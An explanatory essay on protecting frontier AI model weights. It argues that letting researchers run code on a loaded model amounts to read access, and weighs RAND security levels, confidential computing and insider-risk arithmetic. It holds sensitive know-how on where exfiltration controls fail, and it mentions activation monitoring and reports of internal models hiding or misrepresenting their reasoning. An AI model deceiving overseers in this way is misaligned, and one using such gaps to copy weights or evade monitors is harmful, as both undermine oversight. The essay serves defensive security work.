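# Running Code on a Loaded AI Model as a Form of Access to Its Weights

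## Where a model's weights are while researchers work with it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquired in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in one layer after another, and turns the result into a prediction of the next word. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time until the predictions are good. Nearly everything the model can do is in those numbers, and the program that does the multiplying is tiny by comparison.

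Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls such models closed, meaning that outsiders can reach them only through a chat product or an API, which lets other programs send requests. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and run, retrain or inspect them. Inside the company, though, researchers train a closed model, test it and examine its internals every day, and each time some set of machines has to hold a working copy. When a developer states that only a few employees can access the weights, whether that is true depends on what counts as access, and therefore on where the weights are during ordinary research.

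### How large a model is

Each weight (engineers also say "parameter") takes up a fixed number of bits in storage, so the size of a model is a multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3, an open model released in 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights at 4 bits each. The weights therefore take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. The actual files are somewhat larger because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision in training, the same model would need 5,600 gigabytes.

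Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and outside estimates are poor. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, based on how many obscure facts it could recall. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code, corrected two problems in the method and got about 1.5 trillion. They trust neither figure. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 4,850 gigabytes by the first estimate and 750 by the second, so "a terabyte or a few" (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes) is about as precise as an outsider can be. The size matters for security because someone can email or memorize a document of a few pages, whereas a terabyte takes time to move and the transfer is easier to notice.

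### What a thief gets

Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to figures that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites in its study of how to protect weights. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. RAND lists only two other requirements, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the layout of the layers. In 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

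Most of the developer's safeguards do not protect a copy of the weights running on someone else's machines, because the request filters, the logs of what users ask and the staff who close abusive accounts are all part of the developer's own service. The copy does keep its training to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that with further training. Thiergart (2025) listed this among the main harms of theft in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The owner also cannot recall a copy once it has spread.

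Two early leaks involved models that developers had shared with selected outsiders. In 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers and officials whom it approved case by case. Within weeks a user of the message board 4chan had posted a download link, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown requests, but people on the board already claimed to be running the model. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

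Mistral's weights, and probably Meta's, got out through someone who had received them legitimately. The files were also small. The 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits, less than a tenth of the size of Kimi K3 when compressed. Both developers had already given copies to people outside the company. The owner of a closed frontier model mostly avoids doing that, and the copies that matter are in its own data centres.

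### What researchers run

Frontier models are too large for a desktop computer. Researchers work on them by submitting programs, called jobs, to a cluster of machines fitted with accelerators. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs, that holds weights in its own memory and does the model's multiplications quickly.

A training job shows the model enormous amounts of text. At each step it compares the model's guess with the actual next word, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Such a job can occupy thousands of accelerators for months. At intervals it saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights, so that the work is not lost in a crash.

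Fine-tuning takes the weights of a working model and trains them further on narrower material. This material may be examples of good answers or, in reinforcement learning, tasks on which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Much research therefore begins by loading a finished model and changing it.

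Evaluation jobs give the model questions or tasks and score its output, without changing the weights. Some also give it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

Researchers run interpretability jobs to find out how the model arrives at its answers. They record the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a text, and may alter some of them midway to see how the output changes. Sometimes they analyse the weights directly.

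### One job from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new model gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English. She writes a program that names the model, loads two sets of questions and scores the replies. Then she submits it from her work account, which needs permission to start jobs on the cluster.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlines such a cluster. The company's research machines run in Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many computers. An employee's role determines what their account may do. Each job runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on privileges and network connections. These rules restrict what a program can access but do not check what it computes.

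Next the scheduler, the part of the system that allocates machines, finds enough free accelerators and starts the program on them. No one has to approve this step. The scheduler is permitted to start programs on those machines, while the researcher may not be allowed to log in to them.

The job must then fetch the weights, which are kept in a storage system as encrypted files. A separate key management service holds the keys that decrypt them. RAND recommends this arrangement from its second security level upwards. The job typically authenticates to both systems with its own identity rather than the researcher's. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it restricts its stored secrets to authorised "workloads and users". A workload is a job, and it can have a permission that the person who started it lacks.

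Weights can be decrypted on the machine that hosts the accelerators or, in a stricter design, on the accelerators themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's proposal for the stricter design, in which weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU and only authorised GPUs could decrypt them. In both designs, the weights must be decrypted before the chip can compute with them.

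A 1,400-gigabyte model does not fit on one accelerator, which has a few hundred gigabytes of memory at most. The loading software therefore splits the model, commonly by cutting each large table of weights into strips and giving each accelerator one strip. The accelerators exchange partial results over fast links. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any given token, but the next token may use different ones, so all of them have to be accessible in normal operation. The job as a whole has the complete model, though no single accelerator does.

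The researcher's code now sends the Spanish and English questions through the model and collects the answers. Nobody grants a new permission at this step either, since the code uses whatever access the job received when it started.

When the job ends, it writes scores and transcripts to storage that the researcher can open. A training job would also write new checkpoints, which should go back into the protected storage. The staff who set the network rules decide whether data can leave the cluster. At OpenAI, the rules block outgoing traffic except to destinations on a fixed list.

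### Two different permissions

The researcher in this example never opened the stored file, and she may not have had permission to. At OpenAI, employees need approval from several people to access the storage that holds weights, and that access expires unless someone renews it. Permission to start a job comes through the ordinary rules for research accounts. A company can therefore allow only a few people to open the file while many more run programs on the model all day.

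The second list matters more if starting a job lets a person read the weights in practice. RAND's benchmarks already count both direct access to the weights and code that can access them as sensitive interactions.

Developers cannot avoid the exposure by leaving the weights in storage, because training requires the weights to be on research machines. OpenAI noted in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that both those machines and the credentials that open them are potential targets. RAND acknowledged that researchers might also copy weights to a separate server without anyone tracking it. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected that to become rarer.

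After an incident in the summer of 2026 that involved Hugging Face, OpenAI paused runs of frontier models on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then strengthened isolation for jobs that execute model-written or otherwise untrusted code, reduced standing privileges, and added barriers between risky jobs and the internet. In August, many training and evaluation jobs on Astra, then an unreleased model, had yet to move to the new environments. These measures seem mainly intended to limit what a capable model could do with the cluster. They also make it harder to get data out of the cluster, but they don't seem aimed at programs written by trusted researchers.

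### Security levels and insiders

People in the field compare defences using a scale from the same RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. Each security level (SL) is defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; skilled hackers who attack at random |
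| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions | The most capable states, on the few targets they care about most |

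RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. A year later, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3. Her estimate is informal because developers do not publish their security levels, and it is now a year and a half old.

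The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for research jobs because SL3 is the first level that requires defending against insiders, the people to whom the organisation has given access, such as employees and contractors. SL2 leaves them out, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The levels above SL3 must also deal with insiders, since RAND assumes that each class of attacker can do whatever the weaker classes can.

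The category includes disloyal staff and also outsiders who steal an employee's credentials or take control of the employee's laptop, since they can do what the employee can do. RAND therefore treats measures against insiders as protection against impostors too, and OpenAI gives the compromise of employee accounts as one reason for its approval rules. OpenAI's login system also looks for unusual sign-ins, which may catch an impostor. If it misses one, little else on the path of a job would catch them, because the permissions along that path belong to accounts and to the jobs that accounts start. Someone in control of the researcher's account could submit the same evaluation or a different program, and the cluster would load the weights for it.

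## Why permission to run code amounts to permission to read the weights

A researcher who may start a job that loads a model can normally read every weight in it, because the weights are in the memory of a program that she wrote. Whether she can also carry off a copy is a separate matter. The full argument has four premises:

1. An ordinary job places usable weights in memory that the job's own code can address.
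2. The researcher chooses that code, and it can read that memory.
3. The job's output reaches her in sufficient volume.
4. Nobody checks the code beforehand or stops the job in time.

The first two premises give her read access, meaning that she can obtain the value of any weight. She needs all four to take a copy. Someone with read access alone can study the weights inside the cluster but cannot run the model elsewhere, sell it or post it online. A company could therefore give its whole research staff read access and still be fairly safe from theft, if very little data can leave the cluster. But it could not say that only a few people have access to the weights, if access means being able to read them. Its safety would also depend heavily on its network rules. If an engineer got one wrong, people who could previously only read the weights might be able to take them, without anyone granting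 them a new permission.

### A script that measures each layer

Suppose the researcher who compared Spanish and English answers now suspects that part of the model has become unstable in training. A simple first check is the average size of the weights in each layer, since a layer whose weights are much larger than its neighbours' deserves a closer look. For a layer with n weights, w₁ to wₙ, ignoring minus signs:

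average size = (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) ÷ n

Her script loads the model, calculates this average for each layer and prints the results. If the model has 100 layers, the output is 100 numbers, or 400 bytes at 4 bytes each. If the model is as large as Kimi K3, the script reads 1.4 trillion bytes to produce them.

Every weight appears in one of the sums, so the script needs permission to read the whole model. Ordinary operating systems and accelerators don't offer a narrower permission to read the weights for averaging but not for copying. They control which program may read which region of memory, but once the program has read a value, it can add it to a running total or write it to a file. It wouldn't help much if she estimated the average from a random one per cent of the weights, because her code would pick the sample and would need permission to read any weight it might pick.

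Code running on a loaded model can read its weights through standard functions, without breaking into anything. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training neural networks, has a documented call that goes through all of a model's parameters. Other calls move the parameters from the accelerator to the host machine's main memory and back. Ordinary work depends on functions like these, because training software has to reach the weights to adjust them, and a program has to read everything that goes into a checkpoint to save it. A frontier developer may have written its own framework, but that framework must do the same things to train models. RAND observed in 2024 that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives full access to the weights, though some developers may have restricted their tools since then.

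Code that the researcher did not write has the same access to the weights as her own. Her script imports libraries, those libraries import others, and all of them normally run with the job's permissions. Anyone who can change a library that her job loads can therefore read the weights too. In December 2022, attackers compromised a software package that PyTorch depended on, an incident that RAND includes in its list of real attacks. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they have so many dependencies.

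### Encryption, splitting and containers

Several common safeguards seem to contradict the first two premises. The most obvious, encryption in storage, protects the weights from someone who copies the file without the key, but not from the job, which has to decrypt them. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle avoid this exposure. But in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

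Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the weights are decrypted only on the accelerator, and software on the host's main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. The researcher's code could not reach the weights if it ran only on that processor and someone else supplied the accelerator's program. In ordinary research, however, her code also determines what the accelerator computes, so it can still instruct the accelerator to add up the weights in layer 12.

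Splitting a model over many accelerators makes the researcher's program more complicated, but it does not put any of the weights out of the program's reach, because the whole group of accelerators belongs to one job. The program typically runs as many cooperating copies, each with its own part of the model. To find the layer averages, each copy adds up its own part and the program combines the totals. Splitting would be a real safeguard if different people controlled different accelerators.

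The weights are in the same container as the researcher's code, so the container does not stop that code from reading them. It may well prevent a neighbouring job from reading them, and its network rules affect how much data can leave.

### Jobs that never load the weights

The argument fails for some jobs. The Spanish and English comparison, for example, needed only the model's written answers. If another team ran the model as an internal service, the researcher's script could send it questions and receive text, as a customer's program would. The weights would be in memory on machines where her code does not run, so permission to start the job would not give her permission to read them.

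A company that has moved most of its evaluations to such a service may therefore have far fewer people with effective access to the weights than it has researchers. But if the service lets users attach their own code to the model, for instance to record the numbers that pass between layers, that code may again run on the machine that holds the weights. A user who collects enough answers can also learn something about the model, and RAND recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make.

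In another kind of job, the weights are in the job's memory, but the researcher does not choose the code. She fills in settings, such as the name of the model and the set of questions, for a program that other people maintain. She cannot make the program read out the weights unless the settings let her add code. In research software they often do, because a setting can name a file of code for the program to load. RAND's definition of sensitive material includes both code and configuration files that affect security.

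Permission to run code amounts to permission to read the weights when a job loads the weights and runs arbitrary code, meaning code that the researcher can write or change without approval. Much fine-tuning and interpretability work fits that description. Whether evaluations do depends on how the company has built its tools.

### What turns reading into taking

The script that measures layers returns 400 bytes, which is of no use to a thief. Other legitimate jobs return much more. An interpretability researcher might record 8,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token the model processes. At 16 bits per number, that is 1.6 megabytes per token. A million tokens would produce 1.6 terabytes, more than the weights of Kimi K3.

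If she can download results on that scale, the output she is allowed is large enough to carry the model. If she can only view charts and scores on an internal page, it probably isn't. A fixed list of permitted network destinations, like OpenAI's, does not settle the question, because she may be able to copy data onwards from a destination on the list. Her output only needs to be as large as the model's effective size, which may be far below its size in memory. This premise probably varies more between companies than the other three, and outsiders have little information about it.

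Access logs may not help anyone stop the job in time. RAND expects a log of access to the weights even at SL1, and from SL2 it wants records that nobody can edit afterwards. Such a log might show that a job loaded the weights at 2:05 p.m., but it would show the same kind of entry for every other research job that afternoon. The script that measures layers and a script that copies the model could leave identical entries, because the log doesn't record what the code did after loading the weights.

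Network logs are more informative, but someone has to act on them quickly. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer 1,400 gigabytes in a little over three hours, so an analyst who reads the logs the next morning may identify the culprit but cannot get the copy back. Logs have some value as a deterrent, and RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors what they do with the weights. At SL3, it also asks for automated alerts on unusual traffic and for staff to inspect a sample of interactions by hand.

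The other possibility is to check the code before it runs. Many software companies require a second person to approve changes to a shared product. This suits research scripts less well, since researchers may rewrite them several times a day as results come in. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a security review before sensitive actions, which RAND says may cause significant delay. If a company applied such a review to every job that loads weights, and the reviewers were competent, the fourth premise would be false at that company.

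### What confidential computing does and does not prevent

Many experts have high hopes for confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program is using it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. Confidential computing's effect on the four premises is easy to misjudge because it protects the weights very well against some people and barely at all against others.

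On an ordinary machine, the operating system can read the memory of any program. So can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A cloud provider's administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, might therefore read the weights out of someone else's running job. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines the remedy, confidential computing, as computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment", or TEE. The hardware prevents anything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, from reading its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to accelerators. Nvidia's system protects weights in the GPU's memory and encrypts the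 links between GPUs, so it can also protect a model split across several of them.

The word "attested" refers to proof of what is running. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights reach the TEE as follows:

1. The host starts a program in the TEE, and the hardware measures it by computing a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this TEE can decrypt.
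3. An external key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If it accepts them, it encrypts the key for the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The program in the TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The host only ever handles encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host, and the weights should be safe even then. If a developer rents its machines, this keeps the cloud provider's staff from reading the weights, and it can keep out the developer's own system administrators too. This is a large gain, because these people could otherwise read the weights without submitting a job.

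The researcher's position is different because her code is the program inside the TEE. After step 4, the decrypted weights are in memory that her code can address, so it can read them as it could before. The Confidential Computing Consortium's list of parties that might count as unauthorised includes other programs on the host, administrators, service providers and the owner of the hardware, but not the program that the TEE was set up to run. The Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that the technology deals with threats from outside the workload and does not protect against vulnerabilities within it.

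The most common form of TEE today is the confidential virtual machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, notes that these machines were designed to work like any other virtual machine while hiding their contents from the operator. Existing research code should therefore need little change to run in one, and the script that measures layers will still be able to read all the weights.

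Whether the system restrains the researcher at all depends on which fingerprints the key service accepts. The Confidential Computing Consortium distinguishes three levels of adoption. At level 1, an organisation moves its programs to protected machines, but nobody verifies the attestation. At level 2, the key service verifies the virtual machine but not the applications in it. The Consortium gives the example of a data centre whose Kubernetes machines are identical until jobs arrive, so they all produce the same fingerprint. In a research cluster built that way, the key service would release the key to an approved machine regardless of which script the scheduler then placed on it.

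At level 3 the fingerprint covers the application, and the TEE has no interactive login through which someone could change what runs, so only the exact program that the organisation approved can obtain the key. This restrains the researcher, but the restraint comes from whoever decides which programs to approve. The hardware would attest just as accurately to the fingerprint of a program that copies the weights out, so someone has to read the code to find out what it does.

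Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require an audit of the program that runs the model. This program must be able to decrypt the weights, so they require that it use the weights only as needed to run the model. The parties must be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the finished program matches it, for example by each building the program independently and comparing the results.

Approving one program can allow other code to run. If the approved program is an interpreter, which runs whatever script the researcher hands it, and the measurement covers only the interpreter, then the fingerprint is the same for every script and the company has in effect approved arbitrary code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a key service still accepts a retired program with a known flaw, attackers can start the old version and exploit the flaw to run their own code where the weights are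 unencrypted. Someone who is allowed to edit the key service's rules can also approve a program of their choice.

The design is also for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. One generic program can load many models and may seldom need to change, so it is practical for a company to audit it thoroughly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover training, fine-tuning or interpretability in their paper, but they suggest that developers of dangerous models may want to keep the weights hidden from everyone, including themselves, from the start of training.

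RAND requires confidential computing at SL4, when it is available, under conditions much stricter than those of ordinary research. The trusted execution environment (TEE) may run only prespecified, audited and signed code, and that code may output only the model's response. The script that measures layers would fail the second condition even if an auditor had approved every line, because an average of the weights is not a response from the model. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, concluded more generally that confidential computing alone is not sufficient to secure an entire system.

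### RAND's rules on code and on reading

RAND's category of "sensitive interactions", which applies from SL2 upwards, covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. Only relevant employees may have such access, though this can include the full development team. They must work from the internal network or through a secure connection to it, and confirm their identity with a physical security key, either at every interaction or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last did so. These rules make it harder for an impostor to start a job, but they do not limit what a legitimate researcher's code can read once the job is running.

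SL3 goes further by requiring authorised users to work with the weights only through a software interface that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying. RAND specifies that this rules out direct read access to any copy, even for authorised users, because reading "enables trivial copying".

RAND accepts arrangements that are less strict than the wording of this rule, which appears to forbid reading the weights at all. In one, researchers use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for extracting the weights. In another, they run arbitrary code in an environment that caps its output. In the third, they run arbitrary code on an isolated network and may not carry storage devices in or out of the room. Under the last two, a researcher's program can still read every weight. The rule makes most sense as a ban on reading the weights where they are easy to copy out. A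 company could comply while dozens of its researchers had read access, and an outsider could not tell whether they did from a statement that the company meets SL3.

### Which premise each substitute removes

A developer that wants to protect the weights from theft without stopping research can try to make one of the four premises false. The three main alternatives to taking away researchers' access each target a different premise.

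| Substitute | Premise it is meant to make false | Can the researcher's code still read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | The job's output reaches her in sufficient volume | Yes |
| Restricted job interface | The weights are in memory that her own code can address | No, unless the permitted operations reveal them |
| Weight enclave with reviewed code | Nobody checks the code beforehand | Yes, in the ways that the reviewers approved |

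An output limit interferes least with the work because the researcher can still write any code she likes, but it doesn't change the number of people with read access. A restricted job interface removes read access, but she can run only the operations built into it, which may not include an average for each layer. In a weight enclave, she can propose any program, including one that computes that average, but she must wait for someone to approve it.

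## What research needs from the weights and what restriction costs

How much any of these substitutes would slow research depends on how researchers use their access. A program can have to read far more data than a person needs to get back. For example, the script that measures layers reads 1.4 trillion bytes, but the researcher who wrote it wants only 100 numbers.

Besides the weights, research code may use activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers, and gradients, which measure how a small change in a weight or activation would affect the error. The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of work, though companies organise the work differently.

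| Work | What the code uses | How often the code changes | What people need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Weights, activations, gradients | Rarely during a large run | Measurements of progress |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Weights, activations, gradients | Tasks and graders often, the rest less | Scores and transcripts |
| Capability evaluation | Usually only the model's answers | Often | Answers and scores |
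| Interpretability | Activations, often gradients, sometimes weights | Many times a day | Charts, examples, sometimes large tables |
| Debugging | Whatever is in memory when something fails | Constantly until the fault is found | Usually a few values |
| Performance engineering | Mostly the shapes of the weight tables | Often | Timings |

### Training

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, repeatedly reads and rewrites the weights, so the training program needs their values. The engineers running it rarely look at those values and instead watch measurements such as the error, the speed and the size of the gradients. If the program logs 1,000 such numbers at each of 500,000 steps, at 4 bytes each, the entire run produces 2 gigabytes of logs.

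Checkpoints are far bigger. With Adam, a common method for updating weights, training software often stores 14 bytes per parameter: the weight at 16 bits, a more precise copy at 32 bits, and two running averages at 32 bits each. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, would need 39 terabytes per checkpoint. That data only has to move between the accelerators and protected storage, not to anyone's laptop.

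The code for a large training run changes little once the run has begun, because a mistake can waste the time of thousands of accelerators. Researchers mostly test new ideas beforehand, on small models that they train from scratch. They change the code for these experiments constantly, but the small models' weights are worth little to a thief. A developer with separate machines for the small experiments could therefore keep many pre-training researchers away from frontier weights without disrupting their work much. The engineers on call for the large run are harder to exclude.

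Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use the same ingredients, and people change them more often. They mostly change the examples, tasks and graders, which can stay outside the program that updates the weights. The output is mainly text. A million attempts by the model at 10,000 tokens each produce 10 billion tokens, or about 40 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. Researchers read a small sample and use other programs to summarise the rest.

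RAND suggests that two fixed operations could support this work, one that runs the model forward and one that passes gradients back through it. These operations would be less useful to someone inventing a new way to update the weights, because she wants to change the code that handles the weights.

### Evaluation

Most capability evaluations need only the model's answers, sometimes with the probability it gave to each token. Ten thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each come to about 80 megabytes of text. Researchers often change the questions, tools and grading code, but they can do so without running new code on the machines that hold the weights.

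Some evaluations need more access. A thief could train away a model's refusals, so an evaluator who wants to know what a stolen copy could do may have to fine-tune the model first. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves differently when tested may not want to rely on its answers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the companies' most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it, according to people familiar with them. In such cases, activations offer a second source of evidence.

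OpenAI already uses activations routinely. Since August 2026, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. In the first stage, classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems on to more resource-intensive checks. A finished classifier is fixed code that returns a score, so a researcher could use it without being able to read the weights, but building one requires collecting activations and experimenting with them.

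### Interpretability

Interpretability jobs differ enormously in how much data they produce. Suppose again that each layer of a model has 8,000 activations per token. A probe is a simple test of whether those activations contain some piece of information, such as whether the model is reading code or prose. It needs roughly one number per activation, so at 16 bits per number it takes up about 16 kilobytes.

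A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of patterns, in the hope that a person can recognise what each one stands for. Training one on a single layer, with a billion tokens of text, involves

8,000 activations × 2 bytes × 1 billion tokens = 16 terabytes

That is over ten times the size of Kimi K3's weights. The finished autoencoder is much smaller. If it has a million patterns, it consists mainly of two tables of 8 billion numbers each, which together take up 32 gigabytes at 16 bits. The program can delete the activations after using them, and the autoencoder can stay in the cluster too. The researcher wants to see a list of patterns with a few sample texts for each.

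Other interpretability jobs use gradients to trace which activations influenced an answer, or change some activations midway and compare the results. These jobs usually return little data. A few methods analyse the weights directly, for example to find which parts of one layer feed into which parts of another. Experts disagree about whether such work needs unrestricted reading of the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, said some people believe that certain interpretability research has to read and interact with many of the weights freely, but he called that claim contested.

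The pace of the work is probably a bigger obstacle than the volume of data. An interpretability researcher looks at a result and writes the next few lines of code in response, often within minutes. The security team can build operations in advance for common techniques, such as recording the activations of a chosen layer, but not for techniques that researchers think of as they work.

### Debugging and performance engineering

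An engineer who is debugging can't say in advance what data she will need. If a training run starts producing invalid numbers in layer 61, she wants to stop the program and look at whatever is there. A few values near the fault may explain it, but common tools collect much more. For example, a file that records a crashed program's memory can include any weights the program was holding.

Performance engineers try to make the model run faster. They need to know the dimensions of each table of weights, but for many speed tests they can fill the tables with random numbers. They need the real weights to check whether a model still gives good answers when its weights are rounded to 4 bits. They also need them to measure the load on a model like Kimi K3, which uses different parameters for different tokens, because the real weights determine which parameters are used.

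An engineer who works only with random numbers in place of the real weights still writes code that will later run on the real model. If nobody reviews that code, she can use it to reach the weights, however tightly her own jobs are restricted.

### What the work needs and what the tools provide

RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. It also notes that many existing workflows provide this access anyway, including popular debugging and interpretability software.

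The first observation is less informative than it sounds, because RAND does not list the uses it has in mind or say how common each one is. The most common use is presumably answering customers' requests, which doesn't require anyone to have read access, so the observation could be true even if nearly all researchers needed read access. The kinds of work described above support a narrower claim, that most evaluation and a good deal of fine-tuning could do without flexible read access today. Exploratory interpretability, debugging and research on training methods would need much better tools to do without it, and perhaps could not do so entirely even then.

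Nevo's remarks in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris fit this reading. He said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously, which he considered far too many. But he accepted that the companies do "in some sense" need hundreds of people to have access, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers. He proposed letting these people keep using the weights through interfaces that make the weights difficult to copy.

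Somebody has to build those interfaces and persuade researchers to use them. When RAND's team raised the idea of working only through predefined code, some employees of AI companies complained. Part of their objection may fade as the tools improve, since a good interface for a common operation only has to be written once. But researchers would still have to wait for a new operation each time they had a new idea.

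### The dispute over small numbers

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to "the low tens". Others said this would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't report how many experts took each side, or whether the security staff disagreed with the researchers. Its SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people for one kind of access and fewer for others.

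Nevo gave a simple calculation in favour of small numbers. Suppose a chief executive is 98 per cent confident that a given employee would not steal the weights, whether for money, under threat or out of conviction. If *n* employees can each take a copy, and their decisions are independent, then

chance that nobody steals the weights = 0.98ⁿ

With 50 employees, the chance of no theft is about 36 per cent, so a theft is more likely than not. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees they could trust even that much. The result depends heavily on the assumed confidence in each employee, as a second column using 99.9 per cent shows.

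| People who could take a copy | Chance of no theft at 98% confidence in each | Chance of no theft at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 74% |

The 98 per cent column is too pessimistic as a forecast. If hundreds of people at each leading company had each posed a 2 per cent risk, insiders would almost certainly have stolen several models by now. The Meta and Mistral leaks seem to have come through outsiders, not staff. A competent spy would not have announced a theft, so the lack of known insider thefts is limited evidence, but it does suggest that the average employee poses a much smaller risk than 2 per cent. The calculation also sets no time period and assumes that people's decisions are independent, which they may not be.

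Nobody can tell an employee who is 98 per cent likely to be trustworthy from one who is 99.9 per cent likely to be, so the number of people with access is one of the few things a company can control. With 300 people, even the 99.9 per cent figure leaves a one-in-four chance of theft.

Loyal employees also add to the risk, because attackers can use their accounts. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager. The attackers got into an employee's personal computer through a flaw in a media program, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. They recorded what the employee typed and used the password to reach sensitive company material. Each additional person with access to the weights adds devices and habits that the security team has to worry about, and a team that can thoroughly check the computers of 20 people can't do the same for 500.

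The experts on the other side could answer that head count is the wrong thing to minimise, because three hundred people who can only ask the model questions are less dangerous than five who can copy the weights. RAND itself says that more constrained interfaces can do much to ease the conflict between security and productivity. If these interfaces work, the company gets most of the security benefit of a small head count while everyone keeps using the model.

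Staffing is also a practical difficulty. Covering one job day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four people at 40 hours each. Covering storage, networks, accelerators, training software and the customer-facing service this way takes 21 people, before counting any researchers. Not all of them need to read the weights, and some could share duties, but a limit in "the low tens" still leaves very little room at a company that is training one model while serving another.

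Those places would probably go first to the people who keep training and paid products running. Safety researchers might then have to judge a model mainly by its answers, which Mills's report suggests are becoming less reliable evidence. Fewer people would be able to notice a problem inside the model, and their mistakes would be less likely to be caught. For anyone who thinks a misbehaving model is at least as dangerous as a stolen one, this is the most serious objection to keeping the number of places very small.

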